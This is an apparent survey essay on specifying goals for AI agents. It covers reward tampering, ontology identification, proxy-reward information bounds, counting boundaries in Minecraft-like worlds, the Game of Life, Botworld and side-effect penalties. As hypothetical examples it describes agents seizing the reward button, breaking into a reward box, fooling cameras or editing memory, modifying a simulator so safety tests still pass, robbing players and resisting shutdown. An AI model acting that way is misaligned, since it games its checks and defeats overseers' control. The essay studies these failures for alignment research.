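*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a similar argument about where the score comes from. If programmers reward an agent by pressing a button when it does something they like, a capable agent will try to take control of the button. The programmers could instead put a sealed box inside the agent that issues rewards based on what happens in the world. Even if the box punishes attempts to modify it, an agent that wants high output from the box still has a reason to break in.

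The remedy is the same as in Everitt and colleagues' grid world, with the box in place of the current reward function. The agent uses the box as it is now to score the predicted outcome of each plan. If the box rewards diamonds in the chest, a plan to break into the box and leave the chest empty scores badly. Daniel Dewey called this kind of agent an observation-utility maximiser in 2011.

If the predictions consist only of future images, this protects the box but not the camera, as in the grid world. Hibbard's remedy also protects the camera, because it applies the goal to the modelled contents of the chest.

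Neither remedy supplies the goal. Demski and Garrabrant note that Dewey's agents can learn it over time, starting from a range of possible utility functions that people have specified. But an agent meant to learn what humans want has to identify humans reliably, and it might find them easier to satisfy after changing them, for example by giving them a drug that makes them care only about the drug.

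### Diamonds made of atoms

A designer has to write a goal about the world in terms of some description of it, and a learning agent may replace that description. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a reference article on AI alignment, illustrates this with an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example uses diamond because its amount seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, so any remaining difficulty comes from the goal.

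The article starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. A program that predicts the agent's camera feed well probably represents the world somehow, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that program. The designer could ask for camera images of diamonds instead, but the agent would then arrange to see them.

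Suppose the designer allows only hypotheses in a readable format. The designer knows about atoms but not nuclei, so every hypothesis describes a universe of indivisible atoms. The number 6 stands for carbon, and each atom has a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent measures the diamond in any imagined future by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

This agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so the simplest one that fits describes a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The counting rule still works on this hypothesis, but it counts the carbon atoms outside the computer, so the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond there. It gives no value to real diamonds, because in its model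 they are only part of the simulation. Arbital says it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave.

A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital uses the term "utility rebinding" for the task of making an agent do this, but gives no formula for it. Part of the difficulty is that a new description can raise questions the old one didn't. A carbon-14 atom has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Whether it counts towards diamond depends on what the designer values, and more physics won't settle it. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know that minds are made of parts, some of which chimpanzees have.

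An agent could run into this problem long before it discovered new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and atoms when it does chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a rule written for the old representation could stop working.

Arbital suggests several lines of research. The designer could describe the structure of diamond in enough detail for a program to search for it again whenever the model changes. The agent could identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It could also ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would then have to find the programmers in its new model, which may be just as hard.

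One commenter on the article objects that the problem comes from the choice of example. In the commenter's view, writing down a model of the world and pointing to the diamond in it was never going to work, and people are tempted to try it because diamond seems so easy to define. An agent that had learned what a programmer is could use the same method to learn it again under a new theory of physics. The commenter still thinks that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

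Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people cope with such changes because everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. Human values don't refer to the lowest level, so they can survive a complete change in physics. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what would happen if the high-level model changed just as radically.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

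De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives a method for moving a goal between two models when both have a finite number of states. In each model, an action moves the world from one hidden state to another with some probability, and each state produces certain sensor readings. Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The method looks for a map φ that translates every state of O₁ into a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a new state s′ is then the average utility of the old states that it translates into:

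U₁(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) × U₀(s).

To find φ, the method also looks for a second map that translates states of O₀ into O₁. With a good pair of maps, either model can be used in place of the other. For example, a program could translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The method makes the same comparison in the opposite direction, and compares the sensor readings too. It measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. A search program then adjusts both maps to make the total divergence as small as it can.

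De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search and the resulting utilities for this goal and for a second goal, standing in the second place from the left.

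| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. With the second goal, the middle place is worth about half a point, although the designer never said it was half as good as the second place. That value comes entirely from how well the states match, so the method settles a question like the one about carbon-14 without anyone considering what the designer wanted.

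De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions.

### What a simulation makes easier

Some of these difficulties disappear in a simulated world. Minecraft's designer can read the update rule, so no later discovery will change what the blocks are known to be made of. Hibbard points out that when the designer knows the world completely, as in chess, the goal can refer directly to parts of a model written in advance. Mayer's planner is in this position. Diamonds are also easy to identify in Minecraft because the game stores them as a specific type of item. Diamond is therefore a basic ingredient of that world, as the atomic agent wrongly assumed carbon was of its own.

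Even so, some cases remain unclear. An agent can craft nine diamonds into one block of diamond, and a program that counts only items called "diamond" would record this as a loss of nine. The way the game describes its world can also change. A 2021 update added a second kind of diamond ore, which a check written for the first kind would miss.

The designer's ability to read the true state also doesn't give the agent a goal about that state. Suppose a neural network learns to play from images. The designer can check exactly how many diamonds it collected and reward it accordingly, but the network's internal model may represent diamonds in a form nobody can read. In that case, the designer can't connect the goal to anything in the model.

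The largest remaining problem is naming things that the simulation doesn't store. In the Game of Life, for example, the entire state is a grid of live and dead cells. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square across and one square down after four steps. No cell moves, and the rule doesn't mention gliders. Steinhart's *Ontology in the Game of Life* uses set theory to construct the glider as an object on a higher level than the cells. In *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, Biehl writes that categorical systems theory still has no account of gliders, and asks how to describe one system moving through another.

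*Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tries to define the glider by its effects. It describes scientists who see only two sensors, 25 squares apart on a diagonal, and notice that the second often fires 100 steps after the first. They look for the mechanism in their model that explains this correlation and call it a glider. But the explanation may include how gliders usually form, from a random arrangement of cells at the start. A glider produced later by another pattern might then fail the test, even if its five cells are the same. By similar reasoning, an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry wouldn't count as a strawberry. ARC accepts this result, although a definition based on shape would include both copies.

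A house in Minecraft raises the same kind of problem. The simulation stores blocks, doors and air, so the designer has to define a house in those terms. A simple program could start at an empty position, spread to every empty position it can reach, and report a house if it finds an enclosed space of at least 18 positions with a door. An agent could pass this test by building a hut on flat ground with a room three blocks long, three wide and two high, which takes 22 blocks for the walls and 9 for the roof, plus the door. It could also dig the same room into a cliff, removing 18 blocks for the room and 2 for the doorway, and add a door. A planner that prefers short plans will dig, because it moves 20 blocks instead of 31 and doesn't have to collect any first. If a suitable cave is nearby, it may only need to add the door, and if the village already has a house, it will do nothing.

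The designer could exclude caves by requiring the walls to be made of planks, but this would also exclude stone houses. With full access to the state, the designer can apply any of these tests without error, but still has to work out which test matches what people mean by a house.

### How much information a safe goal needs

If nobody can define the goal exactly, an approximate one might be good enough. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designer's wishes an approximate goal must contain for a very capable agent to maximise it safely.

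The true reward, r*, gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences. The agent instead receives a proxy reward, r̂, which the designer fixes before the agent learns how its environment works. After learning this, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Both rewards depend only on the outcome, which is what Marklund and colleagues mean by a consequentialist objective. An outcome can be an entire sequence of observations, and the proxy can be a count of passed software tests, a neural network trained on people's choices, or a score based on written principles. The results therefore cover both counters and world-state goals. "As many diamonds as possible" and "a house in an undamaged village" both score outcomes, and either can leave out something the designer cares about.

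Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two values, each achievable without information about the designer's wishes. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward that a policy can achieve when it is chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is usually useless but harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network will probably fall over and lie there. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from maximising a reward function that contains no information about the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot maximising a randomly chosen reward function would do everything in its power to reach outcomes that score well, and those outcomes might look nothing like the world we know.

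The definition places a safety threshold V† between the two and calls any expected value below it catastrophic, so the word can cover quite mild failures if V† is close to V₀. Marklund and colleagues have severe cases in mind, with V̄ near zero and V₀ far above it. In one example, a software agent manages an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the software still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could rule out this failure after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

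Their main theorem says that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. Each outcome has a probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these probabilities. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformative reward function. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coin tosses with the probabilities shown. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

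Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a simplified world in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. Here σ̄ can be left out of the formula, so D is about 4 bits. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, and any single safe outcome almost certainly won't be, so the proxy needs to contain about a million alternatives. At 4 bits each, that comes to 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

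Half a megabyte is easy to supply, so the bound is prohibitive only if far more information is needed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a software agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. But the theorem concerns the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far smaller than the number needed to describe it in full. Picking one out would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe.

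### Assumptions a critic could reject

The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent draws from the same distribution. Learning that one house is good would therefore reveal nothing about the same house with one brick moved. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the highest chance that the agent can reach some outcome in a given group.

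They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. How well this holds depends on the group. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. There is then about a 63% chance that the agent can reach at least one of them, and 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. "A house stands in the village" may describe such a group, since an agent that can't build one house on one plot can usually build another elsewhere.

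The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve. A critic could reply that people's wishes developed in the world they live in, and that many of the things they want already exist. For example, an agent asked to keep a landscape intact can usually do so by leaving it alone.

In a small simulated world, a designer can avoid the bound more directly by marking every possible state acceptable or unacceptable. In the ten-diamond world, the diamonds can be divided between the agent, the chest, the player, the floor and the mine in 931 ways, with no more than five in the mine. Marking each one takes 931 bits, or about 116 bytes. This quickly stops working as the world grows. A Minecraft cube with 16 blocks on each side has 4,096 positions, and even with only two kinds of block it has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible arrangements. The designer then has to use general terms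 such as "house", and the agent can exploit any mistakes in how they are defined.

A simulation's designer can also run it before choosing the goal, as Johannes could have done with his companion's plans. Marklund and colleagues assume the designer can't do this, because the goal comes first. They suggest that updating the goal as the agent acts could reduce the risk, since people could give feedback on what they see and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

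### Limiting what the agent can do

The bound applies to an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy completely. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result about weaker agents. Let P₀ choose at random from the best uninformed policies. A limited agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − D(P ‖ P₀).

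The second term penalises the agent for moving away from P₀, and λ controls how hard it pursues the proxy. The solution multiplies each policy's probability under P₀ by e raised to λ times its expected proxy reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With only two policies, equally likely under P₀ and with expected proxy rewards of 1 and 0, the agent chooses the first 73% of the time when λ is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when λ is 10. Like a quantilizer, the agent favours policies that score well while staying close to a base distribution.

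According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ will produce an expected true reward above V₀. This requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in actual performance. Marklund and colleagues call the result Goldilocks' Law. An agent with too little capability achieves nothing and one with too much causes a catastrophe, but one in between can be useful.

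The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right λ, and the improvement it guarantees could be tiny. The proxy in the proof is a scaled-down version of the true reward plus unrelated random noise. Gentle optimisation helps in this case because the noise is as likely to favour a good policy as a bad one. The errors in a real goal may all favour the same kind of behaviour. If the goal is to maximise the number of diamonds held, for example, robbing the player always raises the count, so even slight optimisation makes robbery more likely.

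## Formal arguments about where the boundary lies

Anyone who gives an agent a goal has to decide which things it covers, where and for how long. They may also have to decide what is part of the agent and what is part of the world. A goal is boundary-dependent if moving one of these lines changes the score of the same course of events. For a count of things inside a line, the bookkeeping is simple:

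change in the count = brought in − taken out + created − destroyed.

Someone who asks for diamonds usually wants new ones dug up, but a maximiser will change whichever of the four terms is easiest to change.

### Which things count

Two of the four counters in the ten-diamond world cover the whole world. "Diamonds above ground" starts at 5, and "diamonds in the world", which includes ore, starts at 10.

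Only mining raises the number of diamonds above ground. If the agent empties the chest or robs the player, it moves diamonds between places that both count, so the total stays the same. The best plan mines all five ore diamonds in 50 steps and scores 10, leaving 10 steps, exactly enough to empty the chest and rob the player. A planner that prefers short plans will stop at step 50, but one that breaks ties at random may go on to steal, because stealing doesn't change the score. The mining doesn't benefit the player, since the five new diamonds are in the agent's inventory and handing them over wouldn't raise the score.

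If ore counts too, mining only moves a diamond from the rock to the agent, and the total stays at 10 whatever the agent does. Every plan is optimal, so a planner that prefers short plans does nothing. The same counter would affect behaviour in a world where diamonds can be used up. In Minecraft, crafting a diamond pickaxe uses up three diamonds, so an agent that maximises the number of diamonds in the world has a reason to prevent players from crafting one.

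Counting diamonds that other people hold removes the motive for theft, but counting ore also removes the motive for mining. The designer therefore has to decide whether digging up a diamond counts as creating one or just moving it.

### Which region counts

Now suppose a neighbour's house outside the base contains 4 more diamonds, and fetching them takes 20 steps. The base is a marked area around the chest, the player and the mine. The agent again has 60 steps, and only diamonds above ground count.

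| Plan | Diamonds in the base | Diamonds on the whole map |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 9 |
| Mine all five | 10 | 14 |
| Fetch the neighbour's four, then mine four | 13 | 13 |

Carrying the neighbour's diamonds into the base adds 4 to the base count and nothing to the map count. Raiding therefore scores higher than mining on the base count but lower on the map count. "Diamonds the agent holds" is the same kind of count over an even smaller region, the agent's inventory, so it rewards taking diamonds from the chest and the player.

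An agent may also be able to move the boundary. If the program defines the base as everything inside a fence, the agent can extend the fence around the neighbour's house and gain 4 without touching a diamond. Fixed coordinates prevent this, but the agent still has a reason to carry diamonds in.

The effect of a condition also depends on the region it covers. An agent told to build a house and keep the landscape inside the base intact can still dig up the neighbour's garden for stone. If the condition covers the whole map, the agent may be unable to build the house without breaking it.

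### Which period counts

Suppose the neighbour will lend the agent four diamonds at any step but wants five back at the next step. If the score is the number of diamonds held after step 60, the agent should borrow at step 60, because it gains 4 points and the repayment falls due after the run ends. If the score is the average number held over the 60 steps, the same loan adds 4/60, or about 0.07 points, so a penalty of 0.1 points per loan would be enough to deter the agent from borrowing.

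Averaging creates a different incentive, because diamonds acquired early count for longer. An agent that empties the chest, robs the player and then mines all the ore averages 6.25 diamonds. If it mines first, then empties the chest and robs the player last, it averages about 2.9. Both plans end with ten diamonds, but robbing the player early gives a higher average. If the neighbour doesn't ask for repayment until after step 60, the agent can also raise its average by almost 4 by taking a long loan at the start. Subtracting what the agent owes from what it holds removes the gain from both kinds of loan.

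The designer has to decide whether a condition must hold only at the end of the run or at every step. If the landscape must be intact only at step 60, the last step, the agent can dig it up and put it back. If it must be intact throughout, the agent can't even put up scaffolding. Neither version covers step 61, when a badly built house might collapse if the simulation includes gravity.

### Where the agent ends and the world begins

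In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger ask how goals about the agent differ from goals about the world. They call the line between agent and world a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. Their model has four sets: environment states, observations the agent can receive, the agent's internal states, and its actions. At each step, the environment produces an observation, which changes the agent's internal state. The agent then chooses an action from that state, and the action changes the environment.

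A utility function can assign value to members of any of these sets, so the designer of a diamond-collecting agent could mean at least four different things.

| What has value | A goal about diamonds | An unwanted way to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment states | Ten diamonds are in the inventory | Take the player's diamonds |
| Observations | The screen shows the number 10 | Put a picture of a 10 in front of the camera |
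| Internal states | The agent's memory records ten diamonds | Edit the memory |
| Actions | The agent makes the movement used for mining | Make the movement in an empty field |

A goal about a game score can be observation-based or environment-based. Xu and Hubinger classify a video-game agent that values seeing its score as observation-based, and an agent that values the number of paperclips in the universe as environment-based. If a game calculates the score from the items in the inventory, an agent that values those items has a goal about the environment. So does an agent that values the number stored in the game's memory, because that number is also part of the world state. That agent could tamper with the number, so a goal about the environment still has to refer to the right part of the environment.

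An agent's behaviour often doesn't show which kind of goal it has. If an agent doesn't know that it can fool its camera, it will collect diamonds whether it values the diamonds or the sight of them. Xu and Hubinger also describe Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. The natural explanation is that she cares about the real world, but she would also refuse if she cared only about her observations and gave a very low value to seeing herself enter the simulation. They suggest preferring whichever description of the goal is simpler.

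Some behaviour does rule out a type of goal. If the whole environment is one switch and the best possible agent always flips it, the agent's goal can't depend only on the switch's position. Such cases are rare, though, so rewarding good behaviour doesn't determine what a trained agent will value. Xu and Hubinger suggest that designers may also need to inspect and reward the agent's internal reasoning, which would require better tools for looking inside it.

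They also point out that the boundary exists only in the model, since a real agent is made of the same material as its surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices made by the person describing it. They start from four conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting to inputs to pursue that goal. Each condition requires a choice. In the case of the boundary, a person feeling their way with a stick could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick, and a learning program that processes images with a neural network could include the whole network or only its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang that even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

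Goals are just as uncertain, because any system that produces outputs can fit some description of a goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

In most simulations, the designer sets the boundary by declaring one object to be the agent. The choice still affects the score. If the agent puts four diamonds in a chest that only it can open, a count of its inventory falls by four, while a count that treats the chest as part of the agent stays the same.

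### A world whose rules contain no agents

The Game of Life stores only live and dead cells, so the designer can't look up which object is the agent. People have built working computers out of these cells, so an agent could in principle exist there as a pattern of cells.

The control question is a thought experiment about how much such a pattern could achieve. A designer sets the cells in a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in the top left corner of a 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ grid, which is only one part in 10²⁰ of the area. The rest of the grid starts at random, and the designer can't see it. The question is whether the designer can choose the cells so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. A possible solution is to build an AI in the corner that senses its surroundings, spreads across the grid and draws the face.

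The goal is a condition on the entire world and doesn't refer to an agent, so any machinery that draws the face must disappear or become part of the picture. A designer could also set a counting goal here, such as maximising the number of live cells. But "cells the agent holds" would be meaningless, because the state doesn't record which cells belong to the agent.

No pattern can produce a smiley face from every possible start, so the simplest version of the question has a negative answer. Suppose the rest of the grid is empty except for the opposite corner, which contains a copy of the designer's pattern turned through 180 degrees. The rule works the same way in both directions, so the grid will always look the same when turned upside down, and a smiley face doesn't. A fairer version therefore requires a pattern to work from at least 99% of random starts. Rivals should then be rare. A grid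 of 10⁶⁰ random cells would contain, on average, about one copy of any particular pattern of 199 cells. Such a pattern would fill a square about 14 cells wide, which is almost certainly too small for a competing agent.

The target also has to be simple, and the match can only be approximate. The whole grid has 2 to the power of 10⁶⁰ possible states, but the designer's square has only 2 to the power of 10⁴⁰ starting arrangements, so most final states would be out of reach even if the rest of the grid were known. Some states can't follow from any earlier state.

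The main practical obstacle is ash, the hobbyists' name for the small stable or blinking patterns that random cells soon settle into. The agent would have to clear it without being destroyed. Hobbyists' experiments in 2021 made a reliable clearing mechanism look more likely, though they didn't prove that one exists. If one does, the solution may not need to be very intelligent. The designer knows the rule and the typical contents of the ash in advance, so a fixed routine repeated across the grid might be enough. This counts against the idea, often paired with the control question, that any small pattern able to control a much larger region must be recognisably an AI.

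### Adding a boundary by substitution

Instantiation takes an agent out of one grid and puts it into another, so the designer can ask what the same agent would do there. It uses three patterns: an agent p with finitely many live cells, a context c that surrounds it, and a mask that marks which cells of c to replace. The result, c(p), matches p wherever the mask applies and c everywhere else. By default, the mask covers the live cells of p and a border one cell wide.

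A goal is then a set P of states of the whole grid. The agent p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if

for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) eventually reaches a state in P.

An eater, for example, is a small pattern that can destroy a glider on impact and then return to its original shape. Let P contain only the grid with the eater and nothing else, and let C contain grids with some number of gliders heading towards the eater. The eater is robust for P within C because it eventually clears the gliders from each grid.

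An agent is retargetable if a small change can give it a different goal. More exactly, p is retargetable for a set of goals if there is one set of contexts C in which, for each of those goals, some slightly altered version of p is robust. For example, the goals of a glider gun, which produces an endless stream of gliders, could be to put a glider in each of the four quarters of the grid, and turning the gun switches between them. The contexts can contain other stable patterns, as long as these don't touch the gun or block its gliders' path in any of the four directions.

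The mask marks the agent's boundary only at the start of the run. After that, nothing in the grid identifies the agent's cells, so the goal has to be a condition of the whole state. The definition also leaves the choice of a period to the designer. Under this version of robustness, reaching P once is enough, while a stricter version requires the grid to enter P and stay there. A glider that crosses a marked square satisfies the weaker version of "this square is alive" but fails the stricter one because it moves on.

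These definitions don't yet separate agents from ordinary objects. Any finite pattern is robust in contexts that add only a few distant cells that die on their own, so a motionless block of four cells counts as an agent. To exclude it, the designer would need to measure how varied the contexts are and how narrow the goal is, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Robustness may also conflict with retargetability. A pattern that works as a computer can pursue many goals depending on the input on its tape, but anything in its surroundings that changes the tape will also change its goal.

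### Botworld

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein built Botworld for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of advanced AI. Botworld's rules treat agents as a distinct kind of object, but other agents can read and destroy them. MIRI's *New Report* explains that the usual separation of agent and environment leaves out some things that can happen to a real machine, such as heat causing errors in its memory. In Botworld, an agent's calculations are part of the environment.

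The world is a grid of squares and walls. A square can hold any number of robots and items. Each robot has a frame, an inventory, a processor and some memory. It can move, lift or drop items, read another robot's memory, destroy another robot, or build a new one from parts. The code that Soares (2014), in *Illiterate Botworld*, published calculates a player's score from that player's home square:

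score = total value of all items in the inventories of robots in the home square.

Games apply this to the final state, so the formula specifies which things count, where and when. A valuable item adds nothing to the score if it is on the floor of the home square or carried by a robot in the next square. A loose robot frame in an inventory can have value, but the frame of the robot carrying it adds nothing. The score doesn't depend on who built or programmed the robot, so if a rival's robot is in a player's home square at the end, everything it carries adds to the home player's score.

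One of the games in *Exploring Botworld* depends entirely on this rule. Two robots each start in their own player's home square, carrying one item worth $1 to that player and $2 to the other. In the game's single step, each robot either stays or moves into the other square. Adding up the inventories in each square gives these scores, with the left player's first.

| | Right robot stays | Right robot moves |
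|---|---|---|
| Left robot stays | $1, $1 | $3, $0 |
| Left robot moves | $0, $3 | $2, $2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better if their own robot stays, whatever the other robot does, but both do better if both robots move than if both stay. Neither robot gains or loses an item, so if each player's score depended on what their own robot carried, moving would make no difference and there would be no dilemma.

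In another game from *Exploring Botworld*, two robots can each rob an undefended "hare" of a low-value item, or attack a shielded "stag" together and take one high-value item each. They have just enough time to get home. A robot that takes an item but arrives a step late scores nothing for its player.

Because robots in Botworld can read one another's programs, an agent's score can also depend on how it reaches its decisions. Suppose a robot will give a valuable item only to a robot running the shortest program that does nothing. An agent that stays still because it calculated that it should has the wrong program and doesn't get the item. It would have to replace its own program to qualify. A model in which the agent affects the world only through its chosen actions can't represent the difference between these two programs.

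### Dollars, rubes and painted money

*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* outlines an even simpler world, a loop of computer memory in which each slot stores a value and records whether it contains money and whether an agent is currently executing it. An agent is little more than a pointer to the next instruction, so its program is data like everything else. To provide a clear way to tell which of two agents is better, the essay proposes placing dollars in the world and having designers try to make their agents collect as many as possible. A program would take a world and some agents, run them and report how many dollars each agent got.

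The essay acknowledges that the world file has to specify where each agent starts, and that this may avoid the hardest part of the problem. A commenter similarly objects that scoring agents by the dollars they collect requires a fixed rule about where each agent ends, which the project was meant to do without. The commenter suggests that agents should instead try to change the world in a particular way, such as by maximising the number of "rubes" (an invented kind of object) anywhere in it.

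The reply agrees that the dollar score seems suspect, but warns that designers might put all their effort into preventing "rube hacking" and neglect the dilemmas they wanted to study. It proposes three alternatives. Agents could try to paint as much existing money as possible in their own colour, with each piece taking paint only once. Each agent could instead have a money counter inside the world that changes only when the agent gets a token. Or agents could maximise energy tokens, which they use up by acting.

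Painted money avoids several of the problems with counting diamonds. Painting the same coin again adds nothing, and no agent can take a painted coin from another's total. The score is a fact about the world, so nobody has to decide what an agent is holding. But the painting rule still has to identify which agent applied the paint, and the agents may race to reach the unpainted coins. Protecting the counter prevents tampering by exempting it from the world's ordinary rules. That works in a simulation, where the designer writes the rules, but it brings back a fixed boundary, this time around the counter. The essay describes a plan and reports no runs, so it offers no evidence about which version works best.

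### Changed compared with what?

A goal such as "leave the landscape intact" needs a baseline, the state of the world against which a change is measured. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's ordinary reward r:

total reward = r − β × d(current state; baseline state).

Here d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to discourage side effects, changes that the stated goal neither requires nor penalises, without the designer having to list them. Three baselines are common, and each can create a bad incentive.

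| Baseline | State used for comparison | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Stop other people and natural processes from changing things |
| Inaction | The world now, if the agent had done nothing since it began | Undo the result of the task after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world now, if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action | Ignore harm that it has already set in motion |

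The starting state works well if only the agent can change the world. But if the player in the ten-diamond world starts mining, the new holes in the rock count as changes, and the agent has a reason to stop the player. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer in a restaurant, and the agent takes the dish off the belt so the customer can't eat it.

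The inaction baseline removes that incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the end of a belt and break, the rescued vase counts as a change from the baseline for the rest of the run. If the rescue earns 10 points and each step of difference subtracts 1, keeping the vase safe for 8 steps leaves 2 points. If the agent instead puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting, and the difference lasts only 3 steps, it keeps 7.

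Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting by penalising each action once, when the agent takes it. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the baseline now includes a safe vase. However, comparing the current state directly with the baseline state misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at that moment, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two predicted futures, one from the current state and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in both. In a simulated world, a program can copy both states and run them forward.

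This penalises the agent for starting a delayed effect but gives it no reason to stop one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. Offsetting would be desirable here because opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas in the rescue example, saving the vase was the purpose. None of the three baselines distinguishes between means and purpose.

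Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) suggests in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent receives it only while the task remains done. The agent would then lose the reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh real side effects, that some tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

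Doing nothing isn't always safe either. An agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it stops acting at almost any point. Krakovna and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline then contains a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. A better baseline might be to keep following the road, but someone has to define that baseline for each task. "Doing nothing" can also mean either that the agent is present but idle or that nobody ever switched it on, and the two can differ if people react to its presence.

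In some worlds, almost any action changes almost everything. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing the world may then stop the agent from acting at all if it is strong enough to have an effect, while a weaker one may allow serious harm. The Game of Life can behave like this, since one extra live cell can change how a large pattern develops. Comparing grids cell by cell would penalise harmless rearrangements of ash, so the designer also has to decide which differences matter.

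*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the word "baseline". Work on side effects uses a baseline to measure how much an agent has changed the world. Other work uses it as a level of performance to beat, such as the result of always leaving the decision to a human. How much an agent changes the world does not determine how well it performs.

More recent work on harm involves a similar choice. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for an action's harm rate, measured against a reference action that the designer specifies or takes from an existing policy. If the reference action is a less invasive treatment, surgery for an early-stage illness can count as harmful because it may cause complications that the other treatment would avoid. The same operation may count as harmful much less often if the reference action is to leave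 a fatal illness untreated.

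## Experiments with agents trained on counts and scores

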